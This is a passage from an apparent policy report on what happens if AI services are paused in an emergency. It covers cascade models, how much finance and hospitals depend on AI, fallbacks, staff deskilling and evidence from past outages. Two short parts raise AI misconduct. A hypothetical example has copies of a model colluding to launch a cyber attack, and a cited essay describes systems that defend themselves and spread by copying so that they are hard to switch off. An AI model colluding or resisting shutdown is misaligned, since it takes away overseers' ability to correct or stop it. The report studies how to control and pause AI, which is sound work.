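The load on the remaining providers grows with each one that stops, until there are none left to overload. Pausing every provider therefore removes this route to a cascade, but it leaves other fallbacks to cover all the lost service. This isn't a reason to pause them all, because with 80% paused, the remaining providers can still serve a quarter of the original demand if they stay up.

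The last column holds only if the other providers stay up by turning away requests beyond their capacity. If they collapse under the excess, as nodes do in Motter and Lai's model, pausing systems that serve 40% of demand leaves all demand unserved instead of 25%. So the ability to refuse requests matters more here than a modest amount of extra capacity. The table's figures also depend on customers being able to switch providers. Some have software that works with only one model, so pausing that model would leave them without service but put less load on the other providers than if they could switch.

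### Switching off more in order to lose less

Disconnecting customers in time would probably have prevented the 2003 blackout in North America, and *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (Motter, 2004) finds a similar effect in model networks. Motter removed the most heavily loaded 0.1% of nodes (five) from networks of 5,000 nodes with 50% spare capacity, and the largest connected part shrank to about 6% of its original size. When he also removed a suitable number of lightly loaded nodes right after the first five, before the overloads spread, the largest connected part kept about 60% of its size.

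This works because a lightly loaded node sends and receives its own traffic but carries little for others. Removing it reduces the load on the hubs and barely affects the rest of the network. Removing links whose traffic had jumped also helped. The cascade continues if there are too few removals, but the removals do most of the damage if there are too many.

An emergency pause takes out the hubs, so it is not a defence of this kind. The defence would be for the remaining providers to drop low-priority work before the displaced customers arrive. In the example above, the others carry 60 units and can carry 75. If they drop 25 units of work that can wait, such as bulk processing of old documents, they have room for all 40 displaced units. They serve 75 units in total either way, but dropping work early lets them choose which 25 to lose and avoid the overload that might bring them down.

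A planned pause has an advantage over an accident because whoever orders it knows when it will begin and can have load removed beforehand. But Motter's calculation relies on knowing every node's load, and a provider may know how many requests a customer sends without knowing whether they come from a hospital ward or a marketing department. Customers would also be losing service to benefit a rival provider's customers, which they are unlikely to accept without a contract or a legal order.

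### When a service loses several suppliers

Some failures spread without any overload, because a service may stop working once it has lost too many of the things it needs. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, describes this with a threshold model, in which a node changes state once a certain fraction of its neighbours have done so. He was mainly interested in how people copy each other's decisions, but he places failures in engineered systems in the same broad class of problem.

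If the threshold for failure is 18% of a node's neighbours, a node with five neighbours fails when one of them does, and a node with ten fails only when two do. Watts calls nodes that fail after losing a single neighbour "vulnerable" and shows that one failure can set off a very large cascade only if vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster across the network. Large cascades are therefore possible only in networks of intermediate density, because a sparse network has too few connections for failures to spread far, and nearly every node in a dense network has enough neighbours to withstand the loss of one.

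In one set of 1,000 trials near the dense end of this range, a single initial failure nearly always died out, but in one trial it spread through the whole network. Nothing distinguished that initial failure from the others beforehand. A long run of minor AI outages without serious consequences would therefore be weak evidence that a large cascade can't happen.

Watts's results apply when very few nodes fail at the start, but in a coordinated pause many would fail together. Suppose a hospital buys software from ten suppliers and can manage if any one of them fails. If four of them run on paused models, it loses all four at once. The hospital may have believed it was well protected because it counted suppliers without knowing which models they used.

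### When each side needs the other

A power station needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which every node depends on a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network. When some nodes fail, their partners fail too. This breaks up the second network, which disables more nodes in the first, and the damage passes back and forth.

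Dependence of this kind makes both networks much more fragile. By itself, a random network whose nodes have four links on average keeps a large connected core until about 75% of its nodes have failed. If two such networks depend on each other, Buldyrev and colleagues' formulas put the limit at about 39%. The collapse is also sudden, with the core containing about 31% of the nodes just before the limit and almost none just after it. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also reports that single networks break down gradually, while interdependent ones can collapse abruptly.

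Most uses of AI don't fit this model, because the dependence runs one way. An AI provider can keep running without a clinic that relies on it. Loops of dependence are more likely to involve the organisations that keep AI running. If engineers at a cloud company use a model to diagnose faults in the data centres that run it, a pause takes away their tool while they are handling an unusual shutdown. A grid company that used AI to balance supply and demand would be in a similar loop, since it powers the data centres. Even there, partial dependence is less dangerous than the total dependence that Buldyrev and colleagues assume, because an engineer who can read the logs without AI can still do the job, though more slowly.

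The models differ on whether hubs, nodes with far more connections than the rest, make a cascade more likely. In Watts's model, having a few such hubs makes a cascade from a random failure less likely. In the interdependent networks of Buldyrev and colleagues, it makes collapse more likely, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. This difference matters less for a pause, which would deliberately hit the largest providers. In Watts's model, when connections are very uneven, the best-connected nodes are far more likely than average ones to set off a large cascade.

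### How well the models describe real grids

Engineers have criticised network models for getting the physics of electricity wrong. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid and measured the damage in three ways. Two measures used only the pattern of connections: the average distance between nodes, and the share of generators each node could still reach. The third came from a simplified model of actual power flows, in which relays disconnected overloaded lines.

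The three measures showed similar trends on average, and by all three, deliberate attacks on important nodes did more harm than random failures. In individual cases, the measures often gave different results. The correlation between lost connections and blackout size was only 0.477, and many disturbances that cut less than 10% of connections caused very large blackouts. The most dangerous type of attack was also different for each measure. In the power-flow model, it was an attack on the nodes that carried the most power, where removing ten nodes blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes.

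Hines and colleagues note that many network models move a failed node's power to its nearest neighbours, although in a real grid a neighbour may take on none of it. Motter and Lai's model sends flow along the shortest routes, which also describes a power grid poorly. When they applied it to a map of the western US grid, they found that losing one heavily loaded node could cut the connected network to less than half its size, even if every node could carry double its normal load. Such a drastic result needs support from a power-flow model before anyone relies on it.

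This criticism applies less to AI. Software sends a request to whichever AI model a programmer has specified, so a network model can assume that a failed provider's work moves to one chosen substitute without contradicting any physical law. But the network model's accuracy is still limited by its rule for where the work goes, and for AI services that rule depends on the settings of thousands of separate companies.

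### What AI services can do that a grid can't

AI requests are more flexible than electricity. They can wait in a queue, a provider can refuse them, and software can control which provider receives them. A bank can leave a summary of the day's complaints until tomorrow, though a fraud check on a card payment has to happen within seconds. This flexibility removes the most dangerous feature of Motter and Lai's model, which is that an overloaded node always fails.

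The advantage depends on how customers' software reacts to a refusal. If it retries immediately, or sends the same request to several providers, the total number of requests rises just when capacity is short. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that use several AI providers, lists cascades of these repeat requests among the faults of simple switching software. Software that waits longer after each refusal avoids most of this extra load.

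Trouble is harder to detect across AI services than on a power grid. Any relay on a grid can detect a power shortage from the frequency alone. AI services have no equivalent signal. A provider can see its own queue, and a customer can see its own errors, but neither can tell how close the other providers are to their limits. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes the broader point that each company in an AI supply chain generally sees only the parts it manages.

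According to *FailureAtlas*, the most dangerous failures in these services are usually silent, because the server reports success even though the answer is corrupted. During a pause, a service that had switched to a weaker or badly configured substitute might appear healthy while giving its users wrong answers. If providers published a common measure of their spare capacity, it would help with overload but not with silent failures.

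### The missing map

Applying any of these network models to a real pause would require knowing which services depend on which AI models. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a study of financial regulation in the United Kingdom, argues that firms building on the same few AI models acquire a shared dependency that no single firm can see or remove. A regulator could see the dependency by collecting information from all the firms about which models they use.

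Cen and colleagues offer the broadest view so far. Starting from 36 large model developers, they extracted relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. They found some indirect links, such as ByteDance's use of OpenAI models through a licence with Microsoft. But private deals are missing, and coverage is best close to the large developers, so it is probably weakest for the hospitals and local services that matter most in an emergency. The data also don't include how much work depends on each relationship or whether there is a fallback.

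AI services that seem unrelated may also run models derived from the same original. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traces 98,436 open models, about 90% of those it examined, to 161 originals. Withdrawing an original wouldn't stop the copies and variants that others already run. But if the variants had inherited the flaw that prompted a pause, an order covering all of them would apply to services whose owners may never have heard of the original.

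Researchers have no map of the real connections between AI vendors and their customers, so they model invented ones. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates how an attack on an AI vendor might spread through 60 fictitious vendors and 220 fictitious banks. The best-connected vendor serves 194 of the banks, so attacks on the most critical vendors unsurprisingly cause the heaviest losses. Leytes warns against reading any of the numbers as a forecast for a real institution. The simulation also lets an attack infect one vendor after another, but a deliberate shutdown would not spread that way.

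Any value of m for AI services is a guess until there are detailed records of real outages to calculate it from. Dobson and Carreras could calculate theirs because American transmission companies must report when each line fails. For AI, customers as well as providers would have to report which services failed after the AI stopped, when each one failed, and which kept working without it.

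## Which critical services depend on AI, and what could take over from it?

Whether a service can safely lose its AI model depends on what the model does, whether the work can continue without it, and what substitute the organisation has ready. Regulators have asked banks about this in some detail. There is less evidence for hospitals, and even less for ambulance dispatch and power grids.

### Direct and hidden dependence

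Both run-time dependence, where a service needs the AI as it operates, and build-time dependence, where people need it only to write or maintain the software, can be direct or hidden. Dependence is direct if the organisation itself uses the model and knows it. It is hidden if a supplier, or a supplier's supplier, uses the model. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, calls these more distant companies "nth-party" providers. A bank might have all four combinations at once:

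| | Direct | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time | The bank's own fraud check calls an AI model | The company that processes its card payments calls one |
| Build-time | The bank's programmers use a coding agent | The company that maintains its payment software uses one |

Hospitals also depend on AI in hidden ways. In 2023 Epic, a large American supplier of health records software, announced that it would build OpenAI's models into its products through Microsoft's cloud. A hospital that uses those features deals with Epic, so a pause of OpenAI's model would affect it through Microsoft and then Epic.

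### Banks and insurers

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI. Of the 105 that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. While 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes within the next year.

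A pause today would therefore take help away from many people in British finance but would probably stop few payments directly. The survey covers only the firms that answered and relies on their own descriptions. It also counts older kinds of machine learning as AI. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56% of the reported systems, and an order to stop the most capable general-purpose models might not affect the other 44%.

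In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that the share of AI systems that firms rate as highly material has fallen from 16% to about 7% since 2024, but their number has risen. Outside companies supply 53% of these systems, up from 35%. A bank may be able to do without a highly material system for a day, so this is only a rough measure of how much would stop if AI were paused.

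The Financial Stability Board judged in October 2025 that financial institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously, with apparently limited use in critical functions. That may already be too reassuring. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* that 74% of the firms they surveyed worldwide were at least piloting AI for customer support and 58% for fraud detection. A fraud check has to finish while the customer waits, so it is among the uses that a pause would disrupt first.

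### Hospitals

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier. These models estimate, for example, which patients on a ward are likely to get worse. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, found that 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI used models from their records software supplier, 52% used models from other companies, and 50% used their own.

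Adoption also varies by records vendor. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports 90% adoption among hospitals that use the leading vendor and 50% among the rest. Predictive models were used by 37% of independent hospitals, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger groups. Independent hospitals would lose less in a pause, but they may also have fewer staff to spare if a struggling neighbouring hospital sends them patients.

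Without risk scores, nurses would still check patients, but they might check them in the wrong order. Administrative uses are growing faster than clinical ones. Between 2023 and 2024, the use of predictive AI rose by 25 percentage points for billing and by 16 for scheduling. A hospital can send its bills a few days late without hurting anyone. Disrupting scheduling is more serious, because a muddled operating list wastes surgeons' time, which the hospital can't recover.

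Many predictive models are small programs built for one purpose, and an emergency pause could leave them running if the order defines its target carefully. A pause is more likely to stop generative AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had it in their health records and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. These figures all measure use, and a hospital would have to try working without the AI to learn how well a ward would cope.

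### Dispatch centres, control rooms and vehicles

No evidence as detailed as the Bank of England's survey seems to be available for emergency dispatch, electricity control rooms or transport, so the argument has to be based on how these systems work.

Dispatch centres can use AI to transcribe calls, translate for callers or answer the non-emergency line. Dispatchers can send ambulances without any of these. But if an AI that answers the non-emergency line stops working, some callers will ring the emergency number instead, and people with urgent calls will wait longer.

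In an electricity control room, AI can forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants. If it were paused, relays would still protect the lines, and operators could use an older forecasting program or yesterday's figures with a wider safety margin. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators lost their alarms without knowing it, which suggests that a forecast that stopped updating without anyone noticing could do more harm than one that visibly disappeared.

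A self-driving car runs its driving software on computers inside the vehicle, so closing an AI provider's API wouldn't normally stop it, but an order covering the driving model itself would. Cars that stopped wherever they were could block roads that ambulances need. The company would need a way to park them first, perhaps using remote staff, and the number of staff would limit how many cars could move at once.

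Outsiders cannot easily tell how many providers are behind these three services. A dispatch centre may buy a complete product and never learn whose model is in it.

### Cyber defence and software

A pause of commercial AI services would affect cyber defenders and attackers unequally, because attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines would keep their tools. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 hurt people who defend computer networks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists the growing capabilities of agents and open-weight models among the reasons cyber and operational risks have become a more prominent threat. Defenders would still have firewalls, scanners and human analysts, but if AI had been sorting thousands of alerts a night, the analysts would get to the serious ones later.

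Software operations depend on AI mostly at build time. Garvey and colleagues found software engineering to be the financial industry's most mature use of AI, fully deployed at 42% of firms and in development at another 33%. A bank's payment system will keep running if its programmers lose their coding agent, but they will have to fix any serious bug that appears during the pause by hand. Garvey and colleagues warn that AI now produces so much code that traditional manual review is increasingly ineffective. The programmers who take over in an emergency might therefore be reading parts of the program closely for the first time.

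### Few providers behind many services

Garvey and colleagues also asked financial firms which companies' models they used, and 76% named OpenAI, 57% Google, 35% Anthropic and 15% DeepSeek. At least 33% must use both OpenAI and Google, since 76% and 57% add up to 133%. Using both doesn't guarantee a backup, because a firm may use one company's model for customer letters and the other's for code, with neither set up to replace the other.

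Among the 130 regulators in the same study, 48% used OpenAI's models, so some officials who would supervise banks through a pause could lose their own tools on the same day. About a quarter of the regulators used no models of this kind.

Cloud hosting for the models is more concentrated. In the UK, the three largest providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms report. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had put the figure at 73%, with 44% for the three largest model providers and 33% for the three largest data providers. The two surveys had different respondents, which may explain part of the rise. Large technology companies also increasingly sell the chips, the cloud service and the model together, which the Financial Stability Board says is convenient for customers but makes leaving harder and more expensive.

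The British government has designated four cloud companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as critical third parties, which brings the resilience of their services to the financial system under official oversight. Wraight's list doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans, yet only 24% of firms claim deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77% for those they build. Some 81% rely on the vendor's assurances and contract. A firm in that position would find it hard to judge whether a substitute was doing the job properly.

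The most useful figure for planning a pause would be the share of critical work that could move elsewhere within an hour or a day. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. It found little sign that authorities were assessing in depth how easily firms could substitute one AI service for another.

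### What could take over

The table gives rough estimates for the main kinds of fallback. The switching times are orders of magnitude rather than measurements.

| Fallback | Time to switch | Capacity | What it may share with the paused model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model from the same provider | Minutes if the provider keeps it ready | Large, if the provider can reuse the paused model's chips | The company, its data centres and logins, and perhaps the flaw |
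| Another provider's model | Minutes if the customer has prepared, otherwise days or weeks | Whatever other displaced customers leave | The cloud company, or the same pause order |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own computers | Minutes if it is already running, weeks if the customer needs new chips | Limited by those computers | The flaw, if both models have it |
| Rule-based software | Minutes if someone has maintained it, months if not | Large, for a narrow range of tasks | The customer's data and network |
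| People | Minutes for staff on duty, weeks or months for new ones | Small | The software and records through which they work |

**An earlier model** is often the easiest substitute because customers can keep the same contract and much of the same software. The provider can redirect requests centrally, so even customers without a backup plan may keep some service. But instructions written for the new model may work badly on the old one. An earlier model is also useless if the provider itself is the problem, for instance because intruders control its servers. It is a doubtful substitute if the pause was prompted by a flaw that both models might share because they were trained similarly.

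**Another provider** avoids those weaknesses but may be overloaded when it is needed. A customer can pay to reserve capacity in advance, but that won't help if the government pauses both providers, or if both rely on the same cloud region and the order closes it. The Financial Stability Board points out that using many providers also makes a firm's infrastructure more complex and harder to manage.

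A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is less exposed to decisions made elsewhere. Small language models need much less computing power than large ones, so a clinic could realistically use one to keep summarising letters. A locally run model is a less convincing replacement for the strongest commercial models in difficult work, and it leaves a government with a harder problem if open-weight models are themselves the danger.

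**Rule-based software** follows instructions that programmers wrote, such as "hold any foreign payment above £500". It shares almost nothing with an AI model, but it can't read a free-form complaint, and it often creates more work for people. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, and its AI flags 0.5% of them for review while its old rules flag 3%. If each review takes five minutes, switching to the old rules increases review time from about 417 hours a day to 2,500. The bank won't have enough staff for this, even if the software takes over instantly and in full.

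**People** can do the widest range of tasks, but there are rarely enough of them. A help desk might receive 10,000 enquiries a day, of which an AI handles 7,000 and staff handle 3,000. If the AI stops and the staff handle 20% more than usual, they answer another 600, which is under 9% of what the AI did. Keeping enough staff to cover everything would have left the company with little saving from using AI. So people can realistically cover only the most urgent work, and somebody has to decide beforehand what that is.

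### Do people keep their skills?

Staff are an even weaker fallback if they have lost the skill or never acquired it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

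That is a drop of about a fifth among experienced specialists within months, which is alarming if real. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to the two periods, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of it. Of these studies, this one is the most relevant to a pause, because it concerns trained people who have to work without a tool they had grown used to.

Experiments on learning have given mixed results. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students mathematics practice with an ordinary chatbot, with a chatbot designed to give hints, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48%, but those students later scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had practised without it. The chatbot that gave hints improved practice scores by 127% and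 avoided most of the harm in the exam.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. AI users who asked it for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

In contrast, an experiment in *Learning Not Cheating* (Lira et al., 2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool wrote better letters without it a day later than people who had practised alone. They seem to have learned more from seeing a good example than from struggling unaided. That is plausible for a letter, where a reader can absorb the pattern at a glance, but less so for finding a faint growth on a moving image.

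How people use AI evidently matters a great deal to whether they can take over from it. An organisation that wants its staff as a fallback could have them do part of their work without AI every week. This would reduce efficiency somewhat, but the Polish result suggests that the experience staff gained before they started using AI may not be enough.

### The safe fallback proposal

A 2024 proposal called "safe fallback" would make such preparations a legal requirement. Companies that provide AI for high-stakes uses would have to keep a tested plan for switching each use to a weaker but more trustworthy system, either an older model or software without AI. The proposal compares this to the rule that hospitals must have backup power. The rationale is that the market will probably provide too few fallbacks, because AI companies and their customers gain from normal operation while much of the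 harm from a catastrophe would fall on everyone else.

In the author's cyber defence example, a company uses OpenAI's newest model to watch for attacks, and OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of that model are colluding to launch one. OpenAI sends a fallback notice to customers who use the model for defence and immediately redirects their requests to the previous model, reformatting the instructions to suit it. It also lowers its threshold for detecting attempts to bypass safeguards. The company calls in human security experts to supplement the weaker model. OpenAI restores the newer model once engineers have understood and fixed the problem.

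The author reported spending only about 15 hours on the proposal and was unsure how it ranked against other priorities in AI policy. Unlike with backup power, it isn't obvious what form a backup for an AI system should take, and the proposal leaves most of that question to later research. The author also suggested that good fallbacks might make AI companies more willing to accept the ability to shut down one another's systems remotely, but didn't know whether that would be desirable.

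Unlike a diesel generator backing up the grid, an older AI model from the same company may have much in common with the model it replaces. A rule that accepted the previous model as a sufficient fallback would work if the flaw was introduced in the latest version, but not if the whole family of models was suspect. For the few uses where an interruption could kill someone, a regulator might reasonably require a second fallback that uses no AI model from that provider.

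### Limiting what an AI is allowed to do

Organisations can also avoid becoming so dependent on AI. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out a "Loss of Control Playbook" for governments and others who deploy AI. The report notes that experts don't agree on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control, or at what level, so it concentrates on three things that people can already decide.

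An AI's deployment context is where it is used and what it is used for. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps the same army choose targets. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and complexity or lack of time makes the failure likely to spread. The Playbook advises deployers to check whether a failure could cascade through connected systems, including those without AI. It would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

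Affordances are the means an AI has to affect the world, such as internet access or an email account. Permissions determine what it may do with them. An AI with access to a social media site might be allowed to read posts but not publish them. Deployers should ask whether the task requires each affordance and what else that affordance would let the AI do, and they should grant only the permissions the task needs. They should also consider that a future system might persuade its users to grant more.

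Stix and colleagues intend this to prevent loss of control, but it should also make a pause easier. For example, if an AI that helps a hospital allocate beds may only suggest moves, nurses still approve each one and can carry on more slowly when it stops. If it can move patients by itself, the nurses may stop keeping track of which beds are free, and the hospital would have to reconstruct that information before anyone could take over.

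According to the report, its advice may not hold for long, because tight limits make an AI less useful and competition will push companies and governments to loosen them. UK finance is still some way from that point. In the full survey, 2% of firms reported broadly autonomous agents, but nearly half already use agents that can act within set rules.

### How dependence obstructs a shutdown

Dependence can also keep people from ordering a pause at all. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a discussion at the UK Foreign Office, lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off. One is that other valuable things have come to depend on it, as with a bank that is "too big to fail". The other five are that it gains power too quickly for people to react, its danger is hard to see, it has no single point of failure, it can defend itself, and it spreads by copying.

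The essay argues that this matters because switching the system off does more damage, which makes it a worse choice even for a neutral decision-maker, and because the damage falls on particular people, who then have a reason to resist even if the AI itself does not. Unplugging the AI would require agreement among parties such as a hospital director, a software company and a government minister, who might see the same evidence very differently. The author expected some of the earliest resistance to come from people emotionally attached to an AI companion, perhaps as much as from those with money at stake.

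A hospital director who objects to a pause may know of a dependence on AI that the government has missed, and patients could die if officials ignore the objection. But a company with little at risk has an incentive to claim the same kind of dependence. Evidence about fallbacks, gathered before an emergency, would help officials judge which claims are true.

Dependence hasn't yet made a stop impossible, since Anthropic was able to withdraw its two models within hours. In British finance, however, 40% of respondents to the 2026 survey rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years.

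## What has happened when AI services stopped suddenly?

AI services fail often but usually return within hours. Each failure resembles a small, unplanned pause and gives some evidence of how people and software respond when a model becomes unavailable. Governments have also ordered a few stops. Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and a US directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks in June 2026. These events delayed much work, but there is little sign that failures spread from one organisation to the next.

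### How often AI services fail

The AI Incident and Disruption Archive (AIDA; Wu, 2026) covers failures from January 2025 to October 2026. It draws on 8,189 reports from providers' status pages, engineers' accounts, web archives, outage trackers, and news and forum posts. Providers often file several reports about one failure. For example, the Chinese lab Moonshot opened 35 hourly tickets during a single outage in July 2026. Merging such duplicates left 5,868 incidents at 30 providers.

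Those 30 include cloud companies and coding platforms. The 17 that train and sell their own models had 3,085 of the incidents. Of these, 709 disrupted software developers' access for between one hour and a day, lasting 3.6 hours on average. At least one of the 17 was having such a disruption in about one hour out of seven. A disruption may be partial, since status pages also report periods when only some requests fail.

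AI providers give no root cause in 95% of their status reports. Among the developer disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud company the provider depended on, 20% from a change to software or settings, and 19% from too much demand. The last figure doesn't show whether the extra demand came from another provider's customers.

### Programs that kept trading

Wu used the archive to study people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared record of transactions that anyone can read). Many of these programs do arbitrage, which means buying a cryptocurrency on one exchange and selling it at a higher price on another. The blockchain records both the release of new programs and every trade by existing ones, so Wu could check separately whether AI outages interrupted people's work building programs and whether they interrupted trading.

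The study covers 8,997 addresses, the account numbers under which operators act. It compares days with outages at OpenAI or Anthropic with other days, allowing for the day of the week and the month. The table gives the estimated effect of an eight-hour outage on the number of addresses that released a new trading program.

| Day | Share of the usual number | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
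| Day of the outage | 67% | 49–92% |
| One day later | 82% | 57–117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51–86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90–169% |

In the model, each hour of outage is assumed to cut releases by the same percentage, about 5% on the day itself. An outage of average length would then cut that day's releases by about a sixth. Wu suggests that programmers interrupted during final testing miss that day's release, while those interrupted at an earlier stage miss one planned for a day or two later. Over all four days, releases were about 15% below normal, so operators hadn't yet made up most of the lost work. The interval for that figure is wide, from almost no loss to 31%.

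The overall number of new programs the operators released, most of which had nothing to do with trading, barely changed during the outages, which makes it less likely that the outages simply fell on slow days. The blockchain doesn't record who uses which AI model, though, so the operators' dependence on AI is inferred from the timing.

Programs that were already running kept trading. During outages at any of the 17 companies, arbitrage continued at 99% of its usual rate (interval 96% to 102%). Wu found no drop in live trading on Base, a second blockchain, in a sample of more than a billion transactions.

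This is good evidence that the operators depended on AI to build their programs but not to run them, though the reason is specific to this kind of trading. Ethereum processes a new batch of transactions every 12 seconds, and a successful program has to decide within milliseconds. A cloud AI model takes several seconds to answer, so these programs couldn't have used one for each trade. A hospital's letter-writing tool does call a model while it works, so it would stop if the model became unavailable.

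Some programs carry out liquidations, in which they repay part of a borrower's debt and receive the borrower's collateral at a discount. During outages, the number of liquidations fell to between about a quarter and a half of its usual level, depending on the sample, which doesn't fit neatly with the other results. However, liquidations come in bursts when prices move, and in some comparisons the number was already low before the outage began. Wu does not explain the shortfall.

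### What people do without their assistant

People may keep part of what they gained from an AI after it stops. Wu cites a finding by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) that customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace during outages, apparently because they had learned better routines from it. The Polish colonoscopy study suggested the opposite, so the effect probably depends on the task. The support agents were also still doing the job when the assistant failed, unlike staff whom an AI has replaced.

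*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a small study from South Korea, asked frequent users to give up AI models for four working days and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Ten people completed the study, including six students, a junior software developer and a private English teacher.

Most participants kept working, but more slowly or to a lower standard. They found web searches laborious after getting used to asking a question and getting an answer. A graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. People often underestimated how long a job would take, and an English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Some were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they thought it would be a burden, though two found people more helpful than the AI. Several felt more ownership of work they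 had done alone.

Participants postponed other tasks. The same graduate student admitted she had been putting things off and ought to start on them now that the study was over. Postponing work is sensible when the AI will be back on Friday, but much riskier in an emergency pause with no end date. It also creates a backlog for when service returns.

The study probably understates the trouble a pause would cause. Participants volunteered and knew the dates in advance, and people whose work could not wait may never have signed up. One undergraduate said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week.

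### Investors who ask ChatGPT

Several groups of researchers have used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors rely on it. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume in US shares fell while ChatGPT was down. The paper concludes that a significant number of investors use ChatGPT in ways that affect their decisions and the market.

Outages don't affect all investors equally. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that small investors began trading in line with an AI-generated measure of market sentiment almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and stopped during outages. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, had followed the same kind of signal long before ChatGPT, apparently with their own tools. A pause of public chatbots could therefore put small investors at a disadvantage to professionals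 who still had such tools.

Less trading for an hour or two isn't a market failure, and it might even reduce a risk. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He examined 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. She argues that ChatGPT leads small investors to trade in the same direction, which adds risk to the whole market. If she is right, that risk should shrink while ChatGPT is down. These studies cover people who consult a chatbot before they trade, so they provide little evidence about agents that trade by themselves.

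### Do displaced users overload the next provider?

Some cases suggest that overload has spread between AI providers, but none is conclusive. In June 2024 ChatGPT was down for almost three hours one morning, and Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had shorter problems at the same time, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). People leaving ChatGPT could have overwhelmed the other two, or a fault in something all three used could have caused the failures. We can't tell which from the timing alone.

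In 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions after OpenAI agreed to let US defence networks use its models. Users moved to Claude, which rose to the top of the app store rankings and then failed for part of a morning. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that the sudden influx may help explain the failure. Those users arrived over several days, while ChatGPT was still available. Pausing a large provider could shift demand much faster.

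The best-documented example is a smaller incident in September 2025 involving GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, which can get the same AI model from more than one supplier. When one supplier had problems, Copilot stopped sending it requests and used the others. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2025) records that over nearly nine hours, 7.83% of requests for Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed, but only 0.46% of those for the newer Claude Sonnet 4. GitHub attributes the failures to this rerouting. More than nine-tenths of requests for either model still succeeded, so the other suppliers evidently had most of the capacity needed.

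The older model did worse, which matters because customers who lose a new model will often fall back on the previous one. A provider may have moved most of its chips to the new model. If it can't quickly move them back, the older model will be short of capacity when demand for it jumps.

*ContinuityBench* shows how badly a switch can go when the software handles it poorly. While testing software that moves conversations from one AI provider to another, *ContinuityBench* (2026) used Google's Gemini as the backup. The failure developed as follows:

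1. The main provider failed, and 100 requests moved to the backup at the same moment.
2. The backup had a strict limit, such as the 15 requests a minute that a free account allows. It accepted a few and refused the rest.
3. The refused requests all waited for the same fixed time and then tried again together.
4. The cycle repeated, generating thousands of requests a minute. The limit never had time to reset, and the switching software itself began to crash.

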